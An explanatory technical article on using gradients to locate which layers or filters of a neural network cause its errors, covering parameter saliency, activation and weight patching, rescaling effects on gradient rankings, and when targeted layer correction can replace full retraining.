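# Tracing a neural network's errors to specific layers with gradients, and when correcting those layers can replace full retraining

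## What it means for a layer to be responsible for an error

Gradient-based error localisation is a family of methods for deciding which part of a trained neural network to change when the network gets certain inputs wrong. An engineer collects some of the failing inputs, computes how strongly the network's error on them depends on each layer, and ranks the layers by the result. The engineer then changes only the top-ranked layers. The main attraction is avoiding full retraining, which is expensive for a large network and can alter behaviour that nobody wanted to alter. The evidence that these rankings identify good layers to change is mixed, partly because researchers use the word "responsible" for several different properties of a layer.

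### Layers, weights and gradients

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. An image classifier takes in pixel values and outputs a score for each class. A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The numbers that pass between layers are called activations, and they vary with the input. Each layer also contains numbers called weights, which training sets and which then stay the same for every input.

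Training uses a loss, a single number that measures how far an output is from the correct answer. For a classifier, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct class, so a confident mistake produces a much higher loss than a hesitant one. The gradient of the loss is the list of its derivatives with respect to the weights. Each derivative is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats this over the training data, usually for many epochs (passes through the whole set).

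Backpropagation is the algorithm that computes all these derivatives in one backward sweep, using the chain rule. A network with two layers and one weight in each is enough to show it:

h = w₁x, y = w₂h

Let w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3, let the input x be 1, and let the correct answer be 6. The network outputs y = 3. With the loss ½(y − 6)², the derivative with respect to the output is y − 6 = −3. Multiplying this by layer 2's input, h = 1, gives a gradient of −3 for w₂. For layer 1, multiplying the same −3 by w₂ = 3 and then by x = 1 gives a gradient of −9 for w₁. Both gradients are negative, so raising either weight slightly would lower the loss.

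A real layer has thousands or millions of weights, so its gradient is a long vector. The length of that vector, the gradient norm, is the simplest score for a layer. To diagnose the model, the engineer computes this score on a failure set, which consists of inputs the model gets wrong. These inputs should come from outside the training data. Levin, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) point out in *Where do Models go Wrong?* that a model trained to convergence has gradients near zero on its training examples, which gives little basis for ranking layers.

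### An image network and a language network

Much of the work on image classifiers uses ResNet-18, an 18-layer network from He, Zhang and colleagues' *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). Most of its layers are convolutions, which slide small filters across the image and record how strongly each filter's pattern appears at each place. A skip connection adds the input x of a pair of convolutions to their output F(x), so the pair only has to produce the difference between its input and the desired output. Batch normalisation, from *Batch Normalization* (2015), follows each convolution. It brings the activations to a standard mean and spread, then adjusts them with a trained scale and shift.

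The names of the parts come from PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet*, a widely used implementation. *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (Pasichnyk, 2026) treats them as seven layer groups. A layer group is a set of neighbouring layers that a method scores and changes as one unit. The table gives the groups' sizes in Pasichnyk's version of the network, which has a smaller first filter and sorts the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. The counts follow from the layers' dimensions.

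| Layer group | Contents | Trainable numbers |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | first convolution | 1,728 |
| bn1 | batch normalisation after conv1 | 128 |
| layer1 | two blocks of two convolutions, 64 channels | 147,968 |
| layer2 | two blocks of two convolutions, 128 channels | 525,568 |
| layer3 | two blocks of two convolutions, 256 channels | 2,099,712 |
| layer4 | two blocks of two convolutions, 512 channels | 8,393,728 |
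| fc | final classifier | 5,130 |

The groups differ greatly in size. Layer4 has three quarters of the network's parameters, while bn1 has only 128, so retraining one group can mean letting most of the network change or almost none of it. Pasichnyk also gives each group a role, from textures and edges in conv1 through shapes and parts in layer3 to high-level features in layer4, which is the usual, rough description of a convolutional network.

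Most language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as a series of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (a multilayer perceptron, here a small two-layer network). Attention moves information between token positions, while the MLP processes each position separately (*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, 2023). Both kinds of layer add their outputs to the residual stream, a vector at each position that equals the token's original encoding plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

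This running sum makes it hard to tell which layer caused an error. Whatever one layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer subtracts it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this. A later block may therefore remove an early block's bad contribution, or amplify it until it changes the answer.

### Three meanings of "responsible"

Suppose a language model solves a maths problem but fails on the same problem with a few typos in it. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (Labiosa, Buff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three senses in which a layer could be responsible for the failure.

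The layer responsible for an error could be the one that the typos disturb most. A researcher can find it by running the model on the clean and the misspelt text and comparing the activations at each layer. Labiosa and colleagues measure the difference as one minus the cosine of the angle between the two sets of activations, and call it sensitivity. Sensitivity takes little compute to measure, but it doesn't show whether the disturbance matters, because activations can change a lot in directions that have no effect on the answer.

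The responsible layer could instead be defined as the one where restoring the correct activations restores the correct answer. Activation patching tests for this by saving a layer's activations from the clean run, substituting them for the same layer's activations in the failing run, and letting the remaining layers compute as usual. If the correct answer returns, the original activations at that layer carried the error. Unlike a comparison of activations, this provides causal evidence, but only indirectly about the weights. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, warn that a component can look decisive under patching because it gathers or amplifies signals from earlier layers, while the ability being studied is stored in another component's weights. They instead transplant weights, one component at a time, from a model that has the ability into a sibling model that has less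 of it.

Finally, the responsible layer could be the one where changing the weights fixes the error. An engineer with a broken model wants to find this layer, whether or not it caused the error. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) draws a related distinction. Its experiments added equal-sized corrections to the activations at six layers of a language model, and one layer responded best. The paper presents this as a result about that intervention and does not conclude that the layer contains the model's own repair mechanism.

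The three meanings can point to different layers. Labiosa and colleagues found this in the language models where they measured all three, and *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) likewise reports that patching and correction work best at different depths.

A layer can be an ideal place to restore the correct output by patching, yet a bad place to repair the error by changing weights. Patching inserts the exact activations that the clean run produced for one input. A weight change has no clean run to copy from, so it must produce a suitable correction by a fixed rule that applies to every input, including those the model already got right.

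Gradient scores come closest to the repair meaning, since a derivative gives the rate at which the loss falls as a weight changes. But that rate holds only for a very small change and only for the inputs in the failure set, so it doesn't measure the damage a larger change would do on other inputs. Levin and colleagues call the weights with unusually large gradients "responsible" for a misclassification. They switched off the high-scoring filters, and in a separate experiment tuned them, to see whether the errors went away. Without such a test, a gradient score is a guess about where a repair might work.

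### An error with two possible causes

The two-layer network from before shows that causing an error and being able to repair it are only loosely related. Suppose its task is to multiply the input by six. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3, it multiplies by three. Raising either w₁ to 2 or w₂ to 6 would make it correct for every input.

Suppose the network originally had w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3 and worked perfectly, until someone halved w₁. The fault is clearly in layer 1, but doubling w₂ repairs the network as completely as restoring w₁ does. For x = 1, a comparison with the original network shows a larger error at layer 2, whose output is off by 3, than at layer 1, whose output is off by 1. Patching in the correct layer 1 activation, h = 2, restores the correct output of 6, which points to layer 1.

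The same broken network could also have started with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 6 and then had w₂ halved. Its weights would be identical to those in the previous example, so its gradients would again be −9 for layer 1 and −3 for layer 2. Ranking by gradient norm puts layer 1 first in both cases, although layer 1 is the damaged layer in only one of them. No score computed only from the broken network and its errors can distinguish the two histories, because both produce the same network. Distinguishing them requires outside information, such as a copy of the network from before the damage. Real networks are neither linear nor this small, but the same ambiguity arises wherever a later layer can rescale or recombine the output of an earlier one.

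Layer 2 cannot always compensate for damage to layer 1. Suppose the damage had set w₁ to 0. Then h is 0 for every input, so it carries no information about x, and no value of w₂ can restore that information. If layer 2 also adds a constant bias b to its output, an engineer could still set b = 6 and get the right answer for x = 1, which is the only input in the failure set. But x = 2 would still be wrong, giving 6 instead of 12, and x = 0, which the damaged network got right by accident, would now give 6 instead of 0.

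An engineer therefore needs to check a correction on more than the inputs that prompted it. Held-out failures are errors of the same kind that the engineer didn't use to diagnose the problem or make the correction, like x = 2 here. New errors occur on inputs that the network got right before the correction and gets wrong after it, like x = 0. The net errors fixed is the number of errors fixed minus the number of new errors.

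### Correcting, fine-tuning and retraining

A targeted correction changes only selected layers or weights of a trained model to fix certain errors. The other weights are frozen, so they still help compute the output but don't change. For example, *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) froze all of Meta's language model Llama-3 except layers 3 to 5, which hold 8.2% of its weights. Training those layers corrected 11.3% of the failures under study, in which a rewording that kept the meaning had changed the model's answer.

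Full fine-tuning also starts from the trained model but updates all the weights. Full retraining discards the trained weights and starts over, usually on corrected data. Correcting only some layers can take much less computation than full retraining. Pasichnyk corrects three of the seven groups of layers in ResNet-18 for 30 epochs, at a tenth of the original peak learning rate (the size of the steps in gradient descent), and compares this with retraining every layer for 200 epochs.

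Papers use these terms loosely. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) uses "fine-tuning" for training only the last convolutional layer, which is a targeted correction as defined here. Pasichnyk writes of "retraining" three layer groups, although they start from their trained weights. The confusion matters when a paper reports savings over full retraining. Any short run takes little compute by comparison, even if it trains badly chosen layers or all of them, so such savings are not evidence that the layers were well chosen.

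This raises the questions of whether gradient scores find the right layer and whether correcting that layer can replace full retraining. Pasichnyk states similar claims as hypotheses. The first is that gradient norms on misclassified images concentrate in a few layers. This claim is weaker than it may seem, because the norms could concentrate in the same layers on correctly classified images. The second is that retraining only those layers fixes errors while saving more than 80% of the compute. In the two-layer network, a score that was highest for the healthy layer could still have led to a perfect repair, so a successful correction does not prove that the score found the cause.

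## Scoring layers and filters on misclassified examples

The two-layer network had one weight in each layer and one failing input, so its gradients needed no summarising. A real classifier may have hundreds of errors and millions of weights, so an engineer has to reduce the derivatives to one score per layer. Several methods do this, and they can rank different layers highest.

### The procedure

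1. Run the trained network on labelled data that it did not see in training, and collect the inputs it gets wrong. Set some of them aside as held-out failures.
2. For each remaining error, compute the loss against the correct label and backpropagate it once. Record the gradient of every layer without changing any weights.
3. Reduce each layer's gradients to a single number, for example by taking the norm for each error and averaging over the errors.
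4. Compute the same number for each layer on a reference set, such as inputs the network gets right, and express the layer's score relative to it.
5. Sort the layers by the result.

The same steps work for the individual filters of a convolution. A convolutional layer has one filter per output channel, so a layer with 512 output channels has 512 filters to score.

Step 1 excludes training data because its gradients are near zero, but the choice of errors matters too. *LayerIF* (2025) scores the layers of language models by estimating how training examples influence the loss on other examples, and it lists as a limitation that an unrepresentative sample of data can bias its scores. Similarly, a failure set made up mostly of night-time photographs gives a ranking that mainly describes errors on such photographs.

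### Averaging over errors and weights

The engineer can average the gradients over the failure set and then take the norm, or take the norm for each error and then average. The order can change which layer scores highest. Suppose layer A's gradient is (3, 0) for one error and (−3, 0) for another, while layer B's is (1, 0) for both. Averaging the gradients first gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 1. Averaging the norms gives A 3 and B 1.

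Both errors are very sensitive to layer A, but in opposite directions, so a small change to A that helps one harms the other. A small change to B can help both. A classifier that mistakes some cats for dogs and some dogs for cats could easily produce gradients like A's. The norm of the average gradient is therefore the better guide when one correction has to fix all the failures. The average of the individual gradient norms shows which layers the individual errors depend on. Backpropagating the mean loss of a batch returns the average gradient, so opposing gradients can cancel by default, before any norm is computed. If an engineer then averages the norms from several batches, the score depends partly on the batch size.

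*Parameter-Level Attribution of Symmetry in Trained Networks Though Parameter-Wise Functional Sensitivity* (2026) avoids cancellation by squaring the derivatives before averaging them over inputs, then taking the square root (the root mean square). It also differentiates the network's output instead of the loss, so it needs no labels. In a network with a single output, using the output instead of the loss wouldn't change the ranking on any one input, because the loss gradient is the output's gradient multiplied by a single number that is the same for every layer, like the −3 in the two-layer network. Computing a gradient on a misclassified example therefore doesn't make the ranking specific to errors. When there are many outputs, the error does affect the ranking because it determines which outputs count most, but the network's general sensitivity still has a large influence.

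A layer's gradient norm also tends to grow with the layer's size, because it combines contributions from all the weights. In Pasichnyk's version of ResNet-18, layer4 has about 65,600 times as many trainable parameters as bn1. If every derivative had the same size, layer4's norm would be about 256 times bn1's, the square root of that ratio. Averaging the absolute derivatives would instead give the two equal scores, although an average can hide a few weights with extreme derivatives in a large layer. Another option is the relative gradient norm, which is the gradient norm divided by the norm of the layer's weights.

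### Comparing errors with correct examples

A layer can score high on errors because it scores high on every example. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) found a similar pattern in language models that make sign errors in mathematics. It measured how much each MLP layer directly favours the sign that the model writes. In five models, the contributions were concentrated in a few of the last layers and rose at the same layers whether the sign was wrong or right, so someone who looked only at the errors could have blamed those layers. Pasichnyk's ranking for ResNet-18, which put layer3 first, also used only the 452 test images that the network got wrong, and choosing layers from it was later found to be no better than choosing at random.

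Gradients tend to be larger on errors than on correct examples in every layer, so a layer's higher score on errors means little unless it rises by more than the scores of other layers. With the usual loss for classifiers, the derivative with respect to the correct class's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the network assigned to that class. This is −0.01 for a correct answer with p = 0.99 and −0.90 for an error with p = 0.10. The second is 90 times as large in magnitude, and backpropagation carries the difference into all the earlier layers. To compare layers, an engineer can divide each layer's score on errors by its score on correct examples. Another option is a reference set of images that the network got right with low confidence, because backpropagation then starts from more similar values.

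Methods without gradients also need a reference. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a language-model agent diagnosing broken vision models missed small faults when it had no trustworthy reference for each layer's activations.

### Parameter saliency

Levin and colleagues made the comparison with other images part of the score itself. Their method, parameter saliency, scores convolutional filters for one image at a time. For an image x with correct label y, the saliency of a weight θᵢ is the size of its derivative:

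sᵢ(x, y) = |∂L(x, y) / ∂θᵢ|

The saliency of filter k is the average over its nₖ weights:

s̄ₖ(x, y) = (1/nₖ) Σ sᵢ(x, y), summing over the weights i in filter k

They then standardise this value with the filter's mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ over a validation set, which consists of labelled images kept out of training:

ŝₖ(x, y) = (s̄ₖ(x, y) − μₖ) / σₖ

The result is the number of standard deviations by which the filter's saliency on this image exceeds its usual value.

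Without standardisation, filters in shallow layers (those near the input) get the highest scores. Levin and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. Early filters detect edges and textures, which appear in almost every image. Shallow layers also have fewer filters, so each one has more influence. And the effects of an early filter accumulate as they pass through the rest of the network.

The following invented numbers show how standardisation can reverse a ranking.

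| Filter | Saliency on this error | Mean | Standard deviation | Standardised saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, in an early layer | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| B, in a middle layer | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| C, in a late layer | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 3.0 |

Filter A has the highest raw saliency and C the lowest. After standardisation, C ranks first because its gradient is far above normal for that filter, while A's is close to its usual value. Standardisation identifies filters that behave unusually on an image, which aren't necessarily the ones where a small change helps most. Here, the loss is still six times as sensitive to a typical weight in A as to one in C.

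The reference set also affects the scores. Levin and colleagues compute the mean and standard deviation over the whole validation set, including misclassified images. Suppose a filter's saliency averages 1 on correct images and 5 on errors, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and a quarter of the images are errors. Over the whole set, the mean and standard deviation are both 2, so a typical error scores 1.5, compared with 4 against correct images alone. Using the whole set lowers the scores of filters that respond to errors in general, relative to filters that respond to a rare kind of error. That may suit the diagnosis of a single image, but an engineer looking for a weakness common to many errors would do better to standardise against correct examples.

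Even with the mixed reference set, Levin and colleagues found higher standardised saliency on misclassified images than on correctly classified ones, with the highest values in deeper layers. They also compared images by their saliency profiles, which list all the filters' scores for one image. On average, 10.8% of a misclassified image's ten nearest neighbours were correctly classified, compared with 89.0% for a correctly classified image.

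### Switching off and tuning the salient filters

To test whether salient filters cause errors, Levin and colleagues used ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each validation image the network misclassified, they switched off the filters most salient for that image by setting their weights and the biases of the following batch normalisation to zero.

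Switching off the 100 most salient filters cut the network's confidence in the wrong class by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for 100 random filters and no change for the least salient filters. Confidence in the correct class rose by less than 2% at best, with around 20 filters off, and fell once enough filters were off. Most of the confidence lost by the wrong class must therefore have gone to other wrong classes. The share of errors corrected peaked at 12%, with about 30 filters off.

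In an experiment in the paper's appendix, Levin and colleagues switched off the salient filters for images that the network classified correctly, and its confidence fell there too. So the filters with high scores seem to be ones that the current prediction depends on, whether it is right or wrong. That would explain much of the 30% drop even if none of the filters were faulty. The comparison with random filters shows that saliency finds influential filters, but not necessarily the ones that cause an error.

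Levin and colleagues also tried to correct filters instead of removing them. They took one step of gradient descent on a single misclassified image, changing only the selected filters, and repeated this separately for more than 10,000 images. Updating the 150 most salient filters, about 0.6% of the total, corrected as many images as updating the whole network. When they updated random or least salient filters for comparison, they scaled up the gradients to match those of the most salient filters. Otherwise the most salient filters would have changed more and could have corrected more images for that reason alone.

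Correcting the image used for the update is a weak test, which Levin and colleagues treat only as a sanity check. For a stronger test, they used ImageNet-v2, a test set collected separately by other researchers. For each image used in an update, they found the ten misclassified ImageNet-v2 images with the most similar saliency profiles. Tuning the salient filters corrected more of these neighbours than tuning random or least salient ones, even though the neighbours' labels were not used in the update. Levin and colleagues repeated the tuning experiment on VGG-19, an older convolutional network.

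This is the paper's best evidence that the scores can guide a repair, but it has limits. The neighbours are images with large gradients in the same filters, so changing those filters is especially likely to affect them. Saliency also discards the sign of each derivative, so two images that need opposite changes to the same weights can have the same scores. For example, the neighbours of a Great Pyrenees misclassified as a kuvasz (a similar white dog) included kuvaszes misclassified as Great Pyrenees. The reported measures also cover only images that were already misclassified. Levin and colleagues acknowledge that tuning introduced new errors, but the comparison doesn't include the net number of errors fixed.

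They also used the salient filters to look for the parts of an image that caused an error. In one case, the network had labelled a great white shark as a killer whale. Some of the pixels that most increased the saliency of the top ten filters lay on a seal and a boat. Hiding the seal alone did not correct the error, but hiding all the most salient areas did. When the researchers pasted the seal and boat into 40 other photographs of great white sharks, the probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, by 3.75% on average. They suggest that the network associates killer whales with sea creatures near man-made structures, because training images of killer whales often contain such structures. If so, the error originates in the training data rather than in the ten filters.

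### From filters to layers

All these tests compare sets of filters. The 150 most salient filters can come from anywhere in the network, and Levin and colleagues did not test whether changing the layer with the most salient filters works better than changing another layer. There is also no obvious way to turn filter scores into a layer score. Suppose three of a layer's 512 filters have a standardised saliency of 6 and the rest have 0. The layer's average is about 0.04, well below that of a layer where every filter scores 0.5. Counting how many of the network's 20 most salient filters are in each layer would favour the first layer, but counts also favour layers with many filters.

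Wang and Sato (2023), in *Understanding Parameter Saliency via Extreme Value Theory*, counted how many of the top filters came from each group of layers. They argue that standardised scores are comparable between filters only if each filter's saliency follows a normal distribution. If one filter often produces extreme values and another almost never does, a score of 3 is much less unusual for the first.

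Their alternative, POT-saliency, estimates how rare a value is for the filter in question. POT stands for "peaks over threshold", a method from the statistics of rare events such as floods. For each filter, they take the validation images whose saliency exceeds the filter's 90th percentile T, and fit a curve called a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses. The probability of exceeding the threshold by more than x is then approximately

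P(s̄ > T + x) ≈ 0.1 × (1 + βx/α)^(−1/β)

where α and β are the fitted scale and shape of the tail. Filters with the smallest probability come first.

The table compares the two rankings. Its first two columns of percentages are for the top 25 filters of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The last two are for the top 20 filters of a ResNet-18 that Wang and Sato trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and tested on photographs of house numbers (SVHN). The groups conv2_x to conv5_x are named layer1 to layer4 in PyTorch.

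| Layer group | ResNet-50, standardised | ResNet-50, POT | ResNet-18, standardised | ResNet-18, POT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 0.1% | 7.2% | 0% | 7.5% |
| conv2_x | 0.6% | 24.8% | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| conv3_x | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 19.8% |
| conv4_x | 24.2% | 15.1% | 2.5% | 31.0% |
| conv5_x | 73.6% | 50.8% | 96.0% | 40.0% |

Some preference for conv5_x is expected because, by Wang and Sato's count, it contains 41% of the filters in ResNet-50 and 52% of those in ResNet-18. The standardised ranking favours conv5_x much more than these shares would predict. Wang and Sato attribute this to the smaller standard deviations of late filters, since dividing by a small number gives a high score. This explanation seems incomplete, because multiplying all of a filter's saliencies by a constant scales the numerator and the standard deviation equally, so the standardised score stays the same. The preference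 for late layers must come from differences in the shape of the saliency distributions, or from errors that affect late layers more.

Wang and Sato then tried a much simpler rule on ImageNet, tuning the filters in conv5_x with the largest raw gradients. It outperformed both rankings by 5 to 10% on every measure. Part of the advantage may come from the size of the update, because their step was proportional to the gradient and so changed filters with large gradients more. Even so, the result weakens the case for using parameter saliency to find faulty layers, since an engineer could do better on ImageNet by always choosing the last group of convolutions.

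The same rule changed almost nothing for the network that learned digits from MNIST and had to read house numbers. That network had never seen colour or cluttered backgrounds, so its early filters probably extracted the wrong features and its late layers could not compensate. Here the POT ranking reduced confidence in the wrong class by up to 6%, compared with 2% for the standardised ranking. Both effects are small, but they suggest that the right depth for a correction depends on the kind of failure, and that ordinary ImageNet errors are a poor test of whether a score can detect that depth.

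### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods differ in what they score and in whether they rely on gradients. *FairFLRep* (2025) resembles parameter saliency. To find weights that cause unfair errors, it combines the loss gradient on misclassified members of a particular group of people with a measure of each weight's effect on the output. It typically scores only the last layer, so it does not determine which layer to change. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) chooses a layer and then looks for suspicious neurons within it, but it needs a clean model to compare with the faulty one. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) separates a ResNet-18's errors into those that arise in the final classifier and those that arise before it, and leaves a more precise division by layer to future work.

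For language models, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, multiply each parameter by its derivative:

WAGᵢ = −θᵢ × ∂L/∂θᵢ

This score measures how much the loss responds to a given percentage change in a parameter, whereas an ordinary gradient measures the response to a change of a given absolute size. A parameter with a value of 2 and a derivative of 0.1 gets the same score as one with a value of 0.1 and a derivative of 2.

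Datta and colleagues tested the score by setting the parameters with the highest or lowest scores to zero. Removing about 1,500 of LLaMA3.2-3B's roughly three billion parameters from either end of the ranking reduced its accuracy to nearly zero on most of the four benchmarks. The result for the lowest scores is surprising because a linear estimate predicts that removing those parameters would reduce the loss. This suggests that a gradient can fail to predict even the direction of the change in loss when the parameter changes are large. The experiment also identifies parameters that the model cannot work without, which are not the same as parameters that cause its errors.

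Most of the parameters with extreme scores were in the last layers, but the average score was typically higher in early and middle layers, so counting extreme parameters would lead to a different choice of layer than averaging. Datta and colleagues used counts to choose which layer to edit when changing a fact in a model. The overall editing score, averaged over two models and four datasets, was 3.38% higher than with causal mediation, the standard way of choosing the layer.

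A separate line of research has moved away from gradients and layers. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) divides a network's weights into components that each perform part of its computation, and uses gradients to decide which components matter for an input. According to the paper, gradients become unreliable when they are very small. For example, when an attention layer takes nearly all its information from one token, a small change to its weights makes almost no difference, although a large change might. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) instead trains a function to predict how far each component can be ablated (weakened or removed) on a given input without affecting the output.

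Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended this approach to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, and tested the components against the most damaging combinations of ablations they could find. They could then edit by hand the part of the model that predicts emotions. Their method shows which components the model uses on an input, so finding the ones behind an error would still require a comparison with correct examples. They also point out that whole layers don't always correspond to individual computations. Where they don't, a ranking of layers can at best narrow down where to look.

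## Why the layer with the largest gradient need not be at fault

A layer's gradient depends on how wrong the output is, on the weights of all the other layers, and on the scale of the layer's own weights. Any of these can give a layer the largest gradient in the network even when it is not at fault, so a ranking by gradient norm can wrongly place a layer with a norm of 18 above one with a norm of 12.

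### The output error appears in every layer's gradient

In the two-layer network from before, both gradients contained the output's error of −3. The same happens in any network with one output f, a correct answer t and the loss ½(f − t)², where the gradient for the weights Wₗ of layer l is

∂L/∂Wₗ = (f − t) × ∂f/∂Wₗ

High scores throughout the network therefore show only that the mistake was a bad one.

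*Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018) gives the gradients for a two-layer linear network with weight matrices U and V, whose product UVᵀ should equal a target M. The gradient is (UVᵀ − M)V for U and (UVᵀ − M)ᵀU for V, so each is the shared error multiplied by the other layer's weights. One layer can therefore have a large gradient because the other layer has large weights.

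In a classifier with several classes, the error shared by all layers is a vector of the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones, which are 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Its length scales every layer's gradient by the same factor, so only its direction can change how the layers rank by gradient size. When the network mistakes a cat for a dog, the gradients depend mainly on the derivatives of the cat and dog scores. Mistaking a cat for a lorry can rank the layers differently because the derivatives of the lorry score replace those of the dog score.

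Levin and colleagues took the higher saliency of misclassified images as support for the idea that salient filters are malfunctioning. But the shared error would produce the same rise in a network that had no faulty filters and was given some ambiguous images. The shared error doesn't by itself explain why the rise was largest in the deeper filters.

Besides the error, the formula contains the output's sensitivity to each layer, which seems to depend heavily on the architecture. Quélennec, Hezbri and colleagues (2025), in *Study of Training Dynamics for Memory-Constrained Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned MobileNetV2, a small image network, on seven datasets with three random seeds each. They ranked its layers by gradient norm divided by the memory needed to update the layer (their "reweighted gradient norm", or RGN, which is different from the relative gradient norm). The rank correlation between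 any two runs was at least 0.8, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones. In networks with skip connections, the first layer of each residual block typically had a much larger gradient than the later layers in the block.

Part of this agreement comes from the metric, since a layer's memory use is the same in every run. The gradients also came from learning new tasks, not from a failure set. Still, the result suggests that very different kinds of error could produce much the same ranking of layers. Two networks of the same design, such as one trained with SGD and one with Adam (two versions of gradient descent), could also have the same top-ranked layers even if they don't have the same fault.

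### Rescaling can reverse the ranking

Between layers, most image networks apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the rest alone. Multiplying its input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c, so multiplying one layer's weights by c and dividing the next layer's by c does not change the network's function.

The smallest example is f = v · ReLU(w · x). Let x = 1, the correct answer be 0, and the loss be ½f². The gradient for w is f × v, and the gradient for v is f × w. The table compares two versions of this network that give the same output for every input.

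| | w = 2, v = 3 | w = 6, v = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output f | 6 | 6 |
| Gradient for w | 18 | 6 |
| Gradient for v | 12 | 36 |
| Relative gradient norm for w | 9 | 1 |
| Relative gradient norm for v | 4 | 36 |
| Gradient × weight for w | 36 | 36 |
| Gradient × weight for v | 36 | 36 |

The two versions of the network make identical mistakes, but the first layer has the larger gradient in one version and the second layer has it in the other.

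The gradients do correctly predict what a step of gradient descent would do. At a learning rate of 0.01, changing only w takes the first version's output from 6 to 5.46, and changing only v takes it to 5.76. In the second version, changing only w gives 5.94 and changing only v gives 3.84. In each case, changing the layer with the larger gradient brings the output closer to 0. But this advantage depends on using the same learning rate for both layers, and with enough steps either layer could correct the output alone. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) also notes that rescaling changes how gradient descent behaves on a ReLU network without changing the network's function.

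Relative gradient norm (RGN) makes the problem worse because it divides a layer's gradient norm by its weight norm. Multiplying the layer's weights by c divides its gradient by c, and the larger weight norm then reduces the score by another factor of c. In the table, c is 3 for w, so its gradient falls by a factor of 3 and its RGN by a factor of 9. RGN is proportional to the percentage by which one step of gradient descent changes a layer's weights, which is useful for setting learning rates but doesn't identify a fault.

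RGN can still be useful. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used it to set each layer's learning rate when adapting image classifiers to changed data. Across seven datasets, this approach had the best average rank of the methods that needed a single training run, 1.29 against 2.71 for full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning each block separately and keeping the version that did best on held-out data was more accurate on six of the seven. So RGN is somewhat informative for networks as trained, even though a rescaled copy of the same network would get different scores.

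The reversal in the example extends directly to networks with more than two layers. In a ReLU network without biases, an engineer can multiply each layer's weights by a positive number, as long as the product of those numbers is 1. Each layer's gradient norm is then divided by that layer's number. The product of the norms stays fixed (in the example, 18 × 12 and 6 × 36 are both 216), but the norms can rank in any order. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) proves a closely related theorem for components that each contain a pair of weight matrices, such as the attention heads of a transformer.

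An attention layer contains several heads, each of which computes which tokens to draw on by multiplying two sets of values, called queries and keys. Kim multiplied the weights behind a head's queries by a number and divided those behind its keys by the same number, which doesn't change the head's output. In the median of 66 tests on layers of text classifiers, this rescaling pushed two of the three heads with the largest gradients out of the top three.

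Kim also took a sentiment classifier and a rescaled version that made identical predictions, and removed the 15% of heads with the smallest gradients from each. The two lists of 22 heads differed in four places. Afterwards, accuracy was 50.92% for the original version, which is close to guessing, and 94.84% for the rescaled one. This was the largest gap in 14 such tests. Although the test involved removing heads rather than correcting layers, it shows that an arbitrary choice of scale can have serious consequences when someone acts on a gradient ranking.

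Such rescaling also happens outside experiments, because some methods for compressing a network first even out the weights of neighbouring layers. An engineer could therefore get one ranking of layers by gradient for the original model and another for its compressed copy. Models that nobody has rescaled are closer to balance. In the eight public models that Kim checked, evening out the paired matrices required factors between 0.837 and 1.077.

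Researchers still use gradient-based scores to choose layers. *Aletheia* (2026) adds up each layer's gradient norms over five batches and fine-tunes the layers with the highest totals. *GRASS* (2026) divides each layer's score by its number of parameters, which corrects for layer size but not for rescaling. *GRASS* describes this score as a measure of short-term effect on training, not of absolute importance.

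### Multiplying the gradient by the weight

In the last two rows of the table, gradient times weight is 36 for both layers in both versions of the network. Rescaling multiplies one factor and divides the other by the same number, so the product does not change. But because the product is equal for both layers, it cannot be used to rank them.

This holds for any ReLU network without biases or skip connections, by a theorem of Euler's. Suppose F is a function of several weights, and multiplying them all by c > 0 multiplies F by c. Differentiating F(cW) = cF(W) with respect to c, and then setting c = 1, gives

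Σᵢ Wᵢ × ∂F/∂Wᵢ = F(W)

Now multiply all the weights in layer l by c. The layer's output grows by a factor of c. Each later ReLU and weight matrix passes that factor on, so every output fₖ of the network also grows by c. Euler's theorem therefore applies to each output. Combining it with the chain rule gives

Σᵢ Wᵢ × ∂L/∂Wᵢ = Σₖ fₖ × ∂L/∂fₖ, summing over the weights i in layer l and the outputs k

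The right-hand side contains only the outputs and the loss, so the total is the same whichever layer the left-hand side describes. In the example, the total is 6 × 6 = 36.

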